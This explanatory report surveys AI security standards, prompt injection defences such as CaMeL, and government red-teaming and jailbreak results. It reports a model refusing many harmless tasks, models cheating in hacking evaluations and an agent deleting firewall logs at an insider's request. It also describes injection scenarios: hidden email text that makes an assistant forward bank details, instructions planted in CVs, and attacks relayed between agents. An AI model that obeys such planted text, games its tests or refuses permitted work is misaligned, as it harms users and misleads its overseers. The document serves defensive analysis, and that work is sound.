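The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to support Article 15(5). CEN and CENELEC opened it to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body's entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 15 July as the closing date. In June, CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), forecast publication on 12 January 2027 and labelled the standard "Not Harmonized". If it is published on time, the Commission will have less than eleven months to review and cite it before the first high-risk rules apply, and companies will have only the rest of that period to implement it.

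CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only risks specific to AI. It leaves the security of servers and networks to conventional standards, which providers still have to follow. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers both AI-specific risks and conventional security.

The draft follows the wording of Article 15. It has separate subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack, a narrower meaning than in NIST's catalogue. Threats to generative AI, including large language models, share a single subclause of about a page. That looks short given the number of prompt injections in ATLAS, although the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

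The draft's definitions could be important in a dispute. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. Stickers on a road sign might qualify, but a wig is not a small change. Its broader definition of model evasion covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so a provider could not safely leave disguises such as wigs out of its tests.

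The draft has much more on testing than EN 304 223, with subclauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. It is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a safeguard achieves its goal. With these, an assessor could reject a test that used the wrong attacks or assumed without good reason that the attacker knew little.

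The draft probably does not set a pass mark for each kind of system. Its subclause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page. The introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure and justify it in its technical documentation. This is sensible because defences go out of date, but it leaves assessors to judge the justification.

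Outsiders have had limited opportunity to judge the draft, prEN 18282, which DIN sells from €149.80, whereas ETSI's standards are free to download. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

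### EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity

Although EN 304 223 is a European Standard about AI security, following it does not by itself satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. The Estonian standards body's entry for its national edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A provider can use EN 304 223 as part of its evidence under the Act, and much of the paperwork will overlap, but the provider would still have to persuade the authorities that it had met Article 15.

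One catalogue lists the stage of ETSI's earlier specification, TS 104 223, as "Citation in the OJ (auto-insert)". This label is not evidence that the Commission has cited the specification in the Official Journal, because "auto-insert" suggests that a database filled in the field automatically.

ETSI does write standards to support other EU laws. In August 2026 it began the approval process for 17 standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software products (Poireault, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, 2026). The first European standard supporting the act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

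These standards matter for AI because of a second route to compliance. A paragraph that the July regulation added to the AI Act treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions there. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and legislators repeated it to make it easier to find. The European Union's explanatory text limits the rule to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so a manufacturer who declares only that its software is patched and encrypted has not dealt with poisoned training data.

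The rules for making standards may also change. *The Brussels Times* reports in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) that the Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. If adopted, it might eventually give documents written outside the Commission's requests a larger role.

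### Should a baseline set a level of resistance?

Under EN 304 223, as under the American controls, a supplier can follow every procedure and still sell a face matcher that can be fooled by one wig in three. Critics can fairly object that such a standard requires a process but not a secure result, and that a certificate might make matters worse if buyers take it as proof that the product resists attack.

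The drafters argue that a baseline has to fit every kind of AI system. ETSI describes its principles as "high-level" and leaves details to the companion documents. A single maximum attack success rate would make little sense for both a film recommender and a face matcher that controls payments, and it would go out of date as attackers improved. JTC 21's drafters add that a safeguard's effect depends on the model, the data and where the system operates, and that defences are more mature for some types of system than others.

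Processes can also help developers find problems that tests miss. If an attacker has bought a web domain that a training set points to and replaced its content, an ordinary accuracy test will probably not reveal it. EN 304 223 requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and recommends recording each web address and the date of collection. If someone reports a poisoned domain months later, a developer with those records can quickly check whether its model learned from the bad pages.

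The drafters' answer justifies not setting one universal figure, but it does not explain why ETSI did not require each company to choose its own. A provision could require developers to state the threat model they assumed, the attack success rate they would tolerate, and the rate that testers measured. This would suit both the film recommender and the face matcher, and it would not need revising whenever somebody invented a new attack. A company could still choose a lax limit, but the buyer would see it.

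For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the AI Act already requires the instructions for use to include the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. The draft standard prEN 18282 has a subclause on those instructions. If the final version requires providers to include the measured attack success rate in the instructions, together with the attacks used and the number of attempts, buyers will be able to compare products before signing a contract.

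## Designing systems on the assumption that the model can be fooled

Suppose the benefits office learns that its summarising model follows one hidden instruction in a hundred. How acceptable that is depends mostly on whether the model can send email as well as write summaries. Some security engineers conclude that assurance should rest mainly on the system around the model. They argue that nobody can yet make a model reliably resistant to attack, but engineers can limit the data it can access and the actions it can take, and an assessor can check those limits.

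The 2025 edition of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy similarly suggests that designers can assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. They might then use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach that material only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

Britain's NCSC made the fullest official argument for this position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned that many security professionals mistake prompt injection for a new form of SQL injection, an older flaw that can be fixed.

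SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a claims website asks for a claim number and pastes whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks of a command:

`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '4471'`

A visitor can type `4471' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the claim number early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition, and the website shows the visitor every claim.

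Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE number = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats the text only as a claim number and finds no match. The programmer doesn't have to recognise an attack, because nothing a visitor types can become a command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

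A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. It receives the office's instructions and the claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Putting tags around the letter does not separate the two, because the tags are tokens too, and the model has only a learned tendency to treat the text inside them differently. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

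He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to constrain the model with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule however persuasive the text is. He also advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He presents this advice as a way of following the earlier version of ETSI's baseline, not as an alternative to a standard.

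David C also recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger cannot send mail from the benefits office's account, so a model that reads strangers' letters should not be able to either. The rule also limits what the model can read. A stranger cannot open the case file, so the model would have to summarise each letter without it.

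### Zero trust and the joint guidance on agents

In August 2025, the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, published design principles for language-model systems. The principles are based on "zero trust", an approach to network security in which a system checks the identity and permissions behind each request, even one from inside the organisation's network. The agencies advise against blindly trusting the outputs or automated actions of a system that an attacker may have compromised, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025).

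Uniandes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a university database, lists six principles. The examples here apply them to the benefits office and are not the agencies' own:

- **Authentication and authorisation:** the summariser has its own account, which can open only the case in hand.
- **Input and output restrictions:** software removes invisible text from letters and rejects summaries that contain links.
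- **Sandboxing:** the model runs on a computer with no route to the internet.
- **Monitoring, reporting and controlling:** staff get an alert when the model requests an unrelated file, and can switch it off.
- **Threat intelligence:** the office follows reports of new attacks.
- **Awareness:** caseworkers know that a summary may contain an attacker's words.

ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short official summary, adds that people should supervise critical decisions. The agencies do not prescribe a particular technology and accept that some risk may remain even if an organisation follows every principle.

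Germany's BSI treats indirect prompt injection as a kind of evasion, whereas NIST gives the two attacks separate identifiers. The BSI's guide to "evasion attacks" on language models is about instructions hidden in websites, emails and code, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States gave firmer advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Until standards mature, they advised putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also said that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide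 which actions need human approval.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent write access to all its files so that it can install security updates. An insider without administrator's rights asks the agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A narrower permission would have prevented the deletion even if the model had been just as easy to fool.

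Claimants' letters are sensitive, so a strict reading of this guidance would bar agents from handling them. But the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many organisations have evidently accepted more risk.

### A mail assistant with and without the right to send

An official at a benefits office has an AI assistant that summarises her inbox every morning. An attacker sends her an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to find messages containing bank details, forward them to an outside address, and delete the attacker's email. Suppose the injection works and the model tries to follow every instruction.

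| Attacker's aim | The assistant can read, send and delete | The assistant can only read and summarise |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the bank details | It forwards the messages | It cannot send them, provided it also cannot open web addresses or load images |
| Defraud a colleague | It asks the payments team, in the official's name, to change an account number | It cannot write to anyone |
| Remove the evidence | It deletes the attacker's email | The email stays in the inbox |
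| Mislead the official | It writes a false summary | It writes a false summary |

An assessor can check the second arrangement by inspecting the assistant's permissions and trying to send a message from its account. The result does not depend on how clever the attacker's wording is, and it remains valid if the supplier replaces the model, but not if somebody later gives the assistant a new tool. This check is much more definite than the judgment ETSI's standard requires, which is whether a model can "withstand" attacks.

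The official has to send her own replies, which is less convenient. The office could let the assistant write drafts for her to approve, but Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The official may also act on the false summary. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a document with a hidden instruction to forward a file to an outside address. If the summary repeats the instruction, the official may forward the file herself.

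### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the letter

Some offices will want an assistant that can send messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents that can still act, all meant to stop untrusted text from triggering a harmful action. In the simplest, the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a more flexible design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two language models.

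Suppose a caseworker asks for a summary of the new letter on case 4471 and wants it sent to her supervisor. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the caseworker's request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter gives the letter to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
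4. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model. It attaches labels that record where the information came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on extending the system, explains.
5. Before using any tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the office's security policies.

The program might look like this:

```
letter  = read_letter(case=4471)
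summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this letter", letter)
send_email(to=SUPERVISOR, body=summary)
```

The line of white text reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The program sends one email, and the privileged model set its recipient before either model read the letter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states the general result that an injection cannot add an action to such a plan and can only make an answer wrong.

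CaMeL needs the labels because a wrong answer can still do damage. Suppose the caseworker asks for a reply to the claimant that draws on both the letter and some confidential notes. The hidden text can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply. Without labels, the program would send that reply as planned. The labels mark the reply as containing information from the notes, which only staff may read, so the interpreter blocks it. It would also block a legitimate reply based on the same notes, unless the office relaxed the policy.

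Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also trusts the person who makes the request. If the caseworker pastes part of the letter into her request, the privileged model will read any instruction in the pasted text.

### What the protection costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of using CaMeL on 97 harmless tasks involving office work, banking, travel and messaging. They divided each task among several agents and ran every agent with and without CaMeL. They also tried 949 combinations of task and attack on each model.

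| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success rate, no CaMeL | Attack success rate, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. Of the 45 it did not refuse, it completed 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with it.

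With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but halved the number of tasks completed. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL lost only 13 of the 97 tasks, but the model had resisted every attack without it, so an office would gain nothing from the defence on these figures alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed, and cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested. The argument for accepting the lost tasks is that CaMeL's restrictions also apply to attacks nobody has tried yet.

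Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds a change of address in a letter can decide to update the record, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allowed for it. Stronger models generally lost less, probably because they are better at anticipating what the data will contain.

The real loss of usefulness may be greater, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the security policies, including the kind that would protect the confidential notes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks. In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran that comparison themselves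 and had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so the result may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL.

### Safe parts can make an unsafe system

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all exploited messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers told one agent to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. CaMeL kept the instruction away from the first two agents' privileged models, but the first agent pasted the summary, with the planted instruction still in it, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added an email to the outsider.

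Their remedy has agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, much as a parameterised query does. No attack then succeeded on any of the five models, although GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0 per cent. An assessor who had checked each agent on its own would have missed the original flaw, so the assessment has to cover the whole system.

Mistakes in the safeguards can also undermine the guarantee. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a new value. Garby and colleagues describe a program in which a variable keeps its old value exactly when a customer's bank balance is high. CaMeL still labels the variable public, so the program can use it to decide whether to send an email, and the recipient learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how information flows through it.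 Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, because the proofs cover only the properties they state.

A boundary also has to exist in practice, and in Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests it did not.

### When the answer is itself the decision

Restricting a model's actions helps least when people or software act directly on its answer. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in their CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. This attack works even if the model has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate copy of the model read each CV. This would stop a candidate from lowering rivals' scores, but the candidate could still raise their own.

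The unemployment office's face matcher has the same weakness. If it mistakes a man in a wig for the person he claims to be, even a perfectly secure program will pay him. Labels would not help, because the photograph is supposed to come from a stranger and to affect the payment.

The office can still limit its losses by adding checks after the match. Suppose staff examine one claim in ten, chosen at random, and recognise every fraudulent claim they examine. A fraudster's chance of getting *n* claims through unnoticed is 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls below 10 per cent after 22 claims. The man who fooled ID.me filed far more than that. Random checks would help much less at a border gate, where one false match may be all the attacker needs, so whoever runs the gate has to know how often the matcher can be fooled.

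## Government testing of AI systems, and what a test result can show

Government testers think assurance should rest mainly on attacking a system before anyone relies on it. For example, the operator of a border gate can send people in disguise to find out how often disguises fool it. The testers want skilled people to carry out these attacks and to be given documents, repeated attempts, and sometimes the model's parameters. This access partly makes up for testers having only weeks when a criminal may have years.

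When a test attack gets past an AI system's defences, it provides direct evidence about those defences, which control lists and baseline standards do not guarantee. A test in which no attack succeeds is harder to interpret.

### What the two institutes test

Two government bodies do most of the published testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's science department, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and in summer 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

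Their results are easy to misread because "security testing" covers different questions. Many of the tests measure how well a model can attack other people's computers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the British institute's most difficult "cyber range" (a simulated network to break into). A buyer can't tell from this result how easily somebody could fool the models.

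Safeguard tests measure whether a user can get help that the developer has forbidden, which NIST's taxonomy calls misuse. Hijacking tests measure whether text from a third party can take control of an agent, as the white type in a claimant's letter might. The benefits office should care most about hijacking, since its caseworkers are unlikely to ask the summariser for forbidden help.

The British institute also studies attacks on training. In October 2025 it published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

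### Access by consent

The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026) point out that the institute depends on the goodwill of the leading developers and that only legislation would change this. So far it has voluntary arrangements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

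In September 2026 the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic proved fragile. The White House asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, because it wanted to make sure first that American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration then reversed its decision, and The Straits Times reported on 12 October that developers could share unreleased models with Britain again (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days, which is long when testing before release has to fit into the few weeks between a finished model and its launch.

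American testers also depend on developers' consent, although the government has made the arrangement more formal. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Ropes & Gray's law-firm summary, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

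The White House finalised its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August. It disclosed neither the document nor the test metrics, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, and had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders do know that the tests concern models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

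The framework has therefore given the US government earlier access to models but, as far as the public can tell, has not produced more evidence about resistance to attack. NIST's centre had published its main hijacking study with the code, so anyone could repeat or criticise the work. Buyers cannot do this with a classified benchmark. The centre's standing has also become less clear. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

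Six companies have made further voluntary promises. They signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) and have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### SABER: attacking vehicles and drones in the field

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI systems in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA, the US military's research agency, argues in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that such results may not show how well the attacks would work in real operations. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a red team that attacks complete military systems outdoors.

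SABER has two exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that is driving itself across rough terrain. In the second, the team tries to make a drone fail its mission. The attackers may combine physical objects, altered data, hacking and radio interference. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), marks eight places where they could strike. Possible attacks range from changing the landscape so that the vehicle collects poisoned training data to putting up a patterned patch that confuses its cameras.

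Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model". The engineers who limit what a fooled model can do would agree. However, the programme excludes language models, so it will not help with summarisers.

The programme scores the red team with a formula. Let *B* be the vehicle's average speed when nobody interferes and *N* its speed under attack, and let *P* = *N*/*B*. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the weights θ add up to one. The red team's effectiveness is

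*R* = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*)

If the three weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, and *T* and *C* are also 0.5, then *R* is 2. If the team later prepares the same attack in half the time, *R* rises to 2.4. This meets Bastian's target of a 20 per cent improvement by the third of four experiments, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Including time and cost is sensible, because a cheap attack is a bigger threat than an expensive one. But a reader who saw only *R* could not tell whether the attackers had got quicker or the vehicle had done worse. Bastian's slides also call 1/*R* a stand-in for security risk, which looks backwards, since 1/*R* falls as the attacks improve.

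DARPA promises experiments that vary how much the attackers know, with white-box, grey-box and black-box access and a further level it calls "hidden-box" (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025). This could be the most useful part of the programme for civilians. If attacks that need the model's parameters fail in the field while crude ones succeed, other testers would know which attacks to focus on.

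Results will take time, because the plan allows four months for preparation, nine for each exercise and a short period for writing up. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $4.7 million contract dating from February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a two-year contract for $4 million. Many of the results may stay secret, because participants in the exercises need security clearance and DARPA has to approve anything they publish. The programme will give the vehicles' developers feedback, but making the vehicles more resistant is outside its scope.

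### One model, four success rates

The US centre's best-known experiment, from January 2025, shows how much a result depends on the testers. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which uses the centre's former initials, describes tests of an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The researchers used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as dealing with email, and the agent encounters a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task.

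The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded against Sonnet in only 11 per cent of cases. The US researchers and red-teamers from the British institute then wrote new attacks aimed at Sonnet. They developed these on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on others, to avoid tuning the attacks to the test cases. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging, although the teams had not designed them for those settings.

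The researchers then looked at five things an attacker might want. The mildest was a harmless email to a stranger. The others were:

- running a malicious program;
- sending out a two-factor login code;
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

A single attempt at each attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between attacks. The malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the computer, had a high success rate. The theft of files had a low one, but the researchers warned against ignoring it because it would do so much damage. When they tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80 per cent.

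| Test of the same model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Strongest existing attack, office tasks | 11% |
| Strongest new attack, office tasks | 81% |
| Five attacker's aims, one attempt | 57% |
| The same five aims, 25 attempts | 80% |

A supplier could honestly advertise the first figure and a competitor could honestly quote the second.

If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43<sup>25</sup>, less than one in a billion, and the measured success rate over 25 attempts would have been practically 100 per cent instead of 80. The attacks must therefore have varied widely, with some working nearly every time and others almost never, however often the researchers repeated them.

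### What a crowd of attackers finds

A government team is small, and its members may think alike. Competitions bring in more people and more ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked AI agents for prize money. It ran on the security company Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the British institute. In one successful attack, a participant used several messages to get an AI medical assistant to look up and reveal another patient's records.

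The UK AI Security Institute counts 62,000 vulnerabilities from this exercise. The count shows that people could make these agents break their rules in many ways, but it is a poor measure of how weak the agents were, because the number of successful attacks rises with the number of participants and the prize money.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Participants found far more successful attacks on some models than on others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant.

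The researchers also tried attacks developed against one model on the others. Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks developed against weak models were less likely to work on resistant ones. A product tested with a ready-made set of attacks may therefore look safer than it is if the set was developed against a weaker model.

### Counting the hours

The British red team often reports how long its experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards. In 2024 the institute found that simple methods worked on all four models it attacked, with harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when testers repeated an attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. By the end of 2025 the time needed to find a universal jailbreak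 had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but adds that testers could still get past every system.

The 40-fold figure applies only to the best-defended models and to certain kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports that on one model his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models with public parameters were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies also found that general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the progress to developers' effort and spending, for example on separate programs that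 scan conversations for signs of harm.

Results from 2026 suggest that a few hours is still enough to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's experts found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's account of the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that the experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

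Hours are in some ways a better measure than a percentage, because an attacker's time costs money. But only the first attacker has to spend the full time, since anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for others to copy in seconds. Attackers can also automate some of the search. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The six-hour figure is how long one very practised team needed with the access it had, and a less skilled attacker might need weeks.

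### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose testers send 300 people in disguise to the unemployment office's face matcher and it rejects them all. The true attack success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts.

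An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. At that rate, about 800 of the roughly 80,000 attempts that ID.me found would have succeeded.

These calculations are correct for a machine that fails at random, like a faulty light switch, but a fraudster doesn't choose a disguise at random. The upper bound assumes that the 300 disguises are a fair sample of those the office will face. If all 300 testers wore wigs, a fraudster who hears about the test will buy a silicone mask. The result doesn't show how the machine handles masks, and testing more wigs wouldn't show that either.

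The 63 per cent figure is for a fraudster whose hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than his first. If he instead learns a little from each refusal, so that his chance is 1 per cent on the first attempt, 2 per cent on the second, 3 per cent on the third, and so on, his chance of having succeeded at least once passes 63 per cent on the fourteenth attempt.

Success may also be concentrated in a few disguises. A success rate of 1 per cent can mean that every disguise has a small chance of working, or that one disguise in a hundred works every time. The tests would give the same figure in both cases, but in the second a fraudster who finds a wig that works can keep using it, as the man who fooled ID.me seems to have done. A success rate can also overstate how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Sending a summariser the same ineffective letter a hundred times achieves little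 more than sending it once, which is why 25 attempts in the hijacking study did not make every attack certain to succeed.

Backdoors are the worst case for this kind of reasoning, because 300 failed attempts, or even 300,000, are no evidence that a model is free of backdoors if none of them contained the trigger.

An honest report would therefore state the bound with its conditions, for example, "with these disguises, these testers and this much knowledge, the rate is probably below 1 per cent". This is less impressive than the bare figure, but an official can use it to ask whether real attackers are likely to do better than the testers did and, if so, what resources they would need.

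### Can anyone compare the figures?

The four rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from one group of researchers testing one model. Figures from different laboratories will usually differ in even more ways. For example, one team may count a harmless email as a successful attack, while another counts only stolen data. Vassilev and colleagues' complaint that results aren't comparable still seems fair.

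Technical choices in testing can change the conclusion, as recent work by the UK AI Security Institute shows. In November 2026 it published a case study on programs that monitor AI agents for bad behaviour, which found that how testers choose which attacks to try can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. Earlier that year, it showed that raising the limit on computing power in tests of AI agents changes their measured abilities and the apparent speed of progress. That finding was about what agents can do, but an automated attacker also has limited computing power, so the same problem probably affects tests of resistance to attack.

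Scoring is another source of error. The UK AI Security Institute found models cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a count of solved tasks is unreliable unless somebody checks how the model solved them. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful or an attack worked, and that model also makes mistakes.

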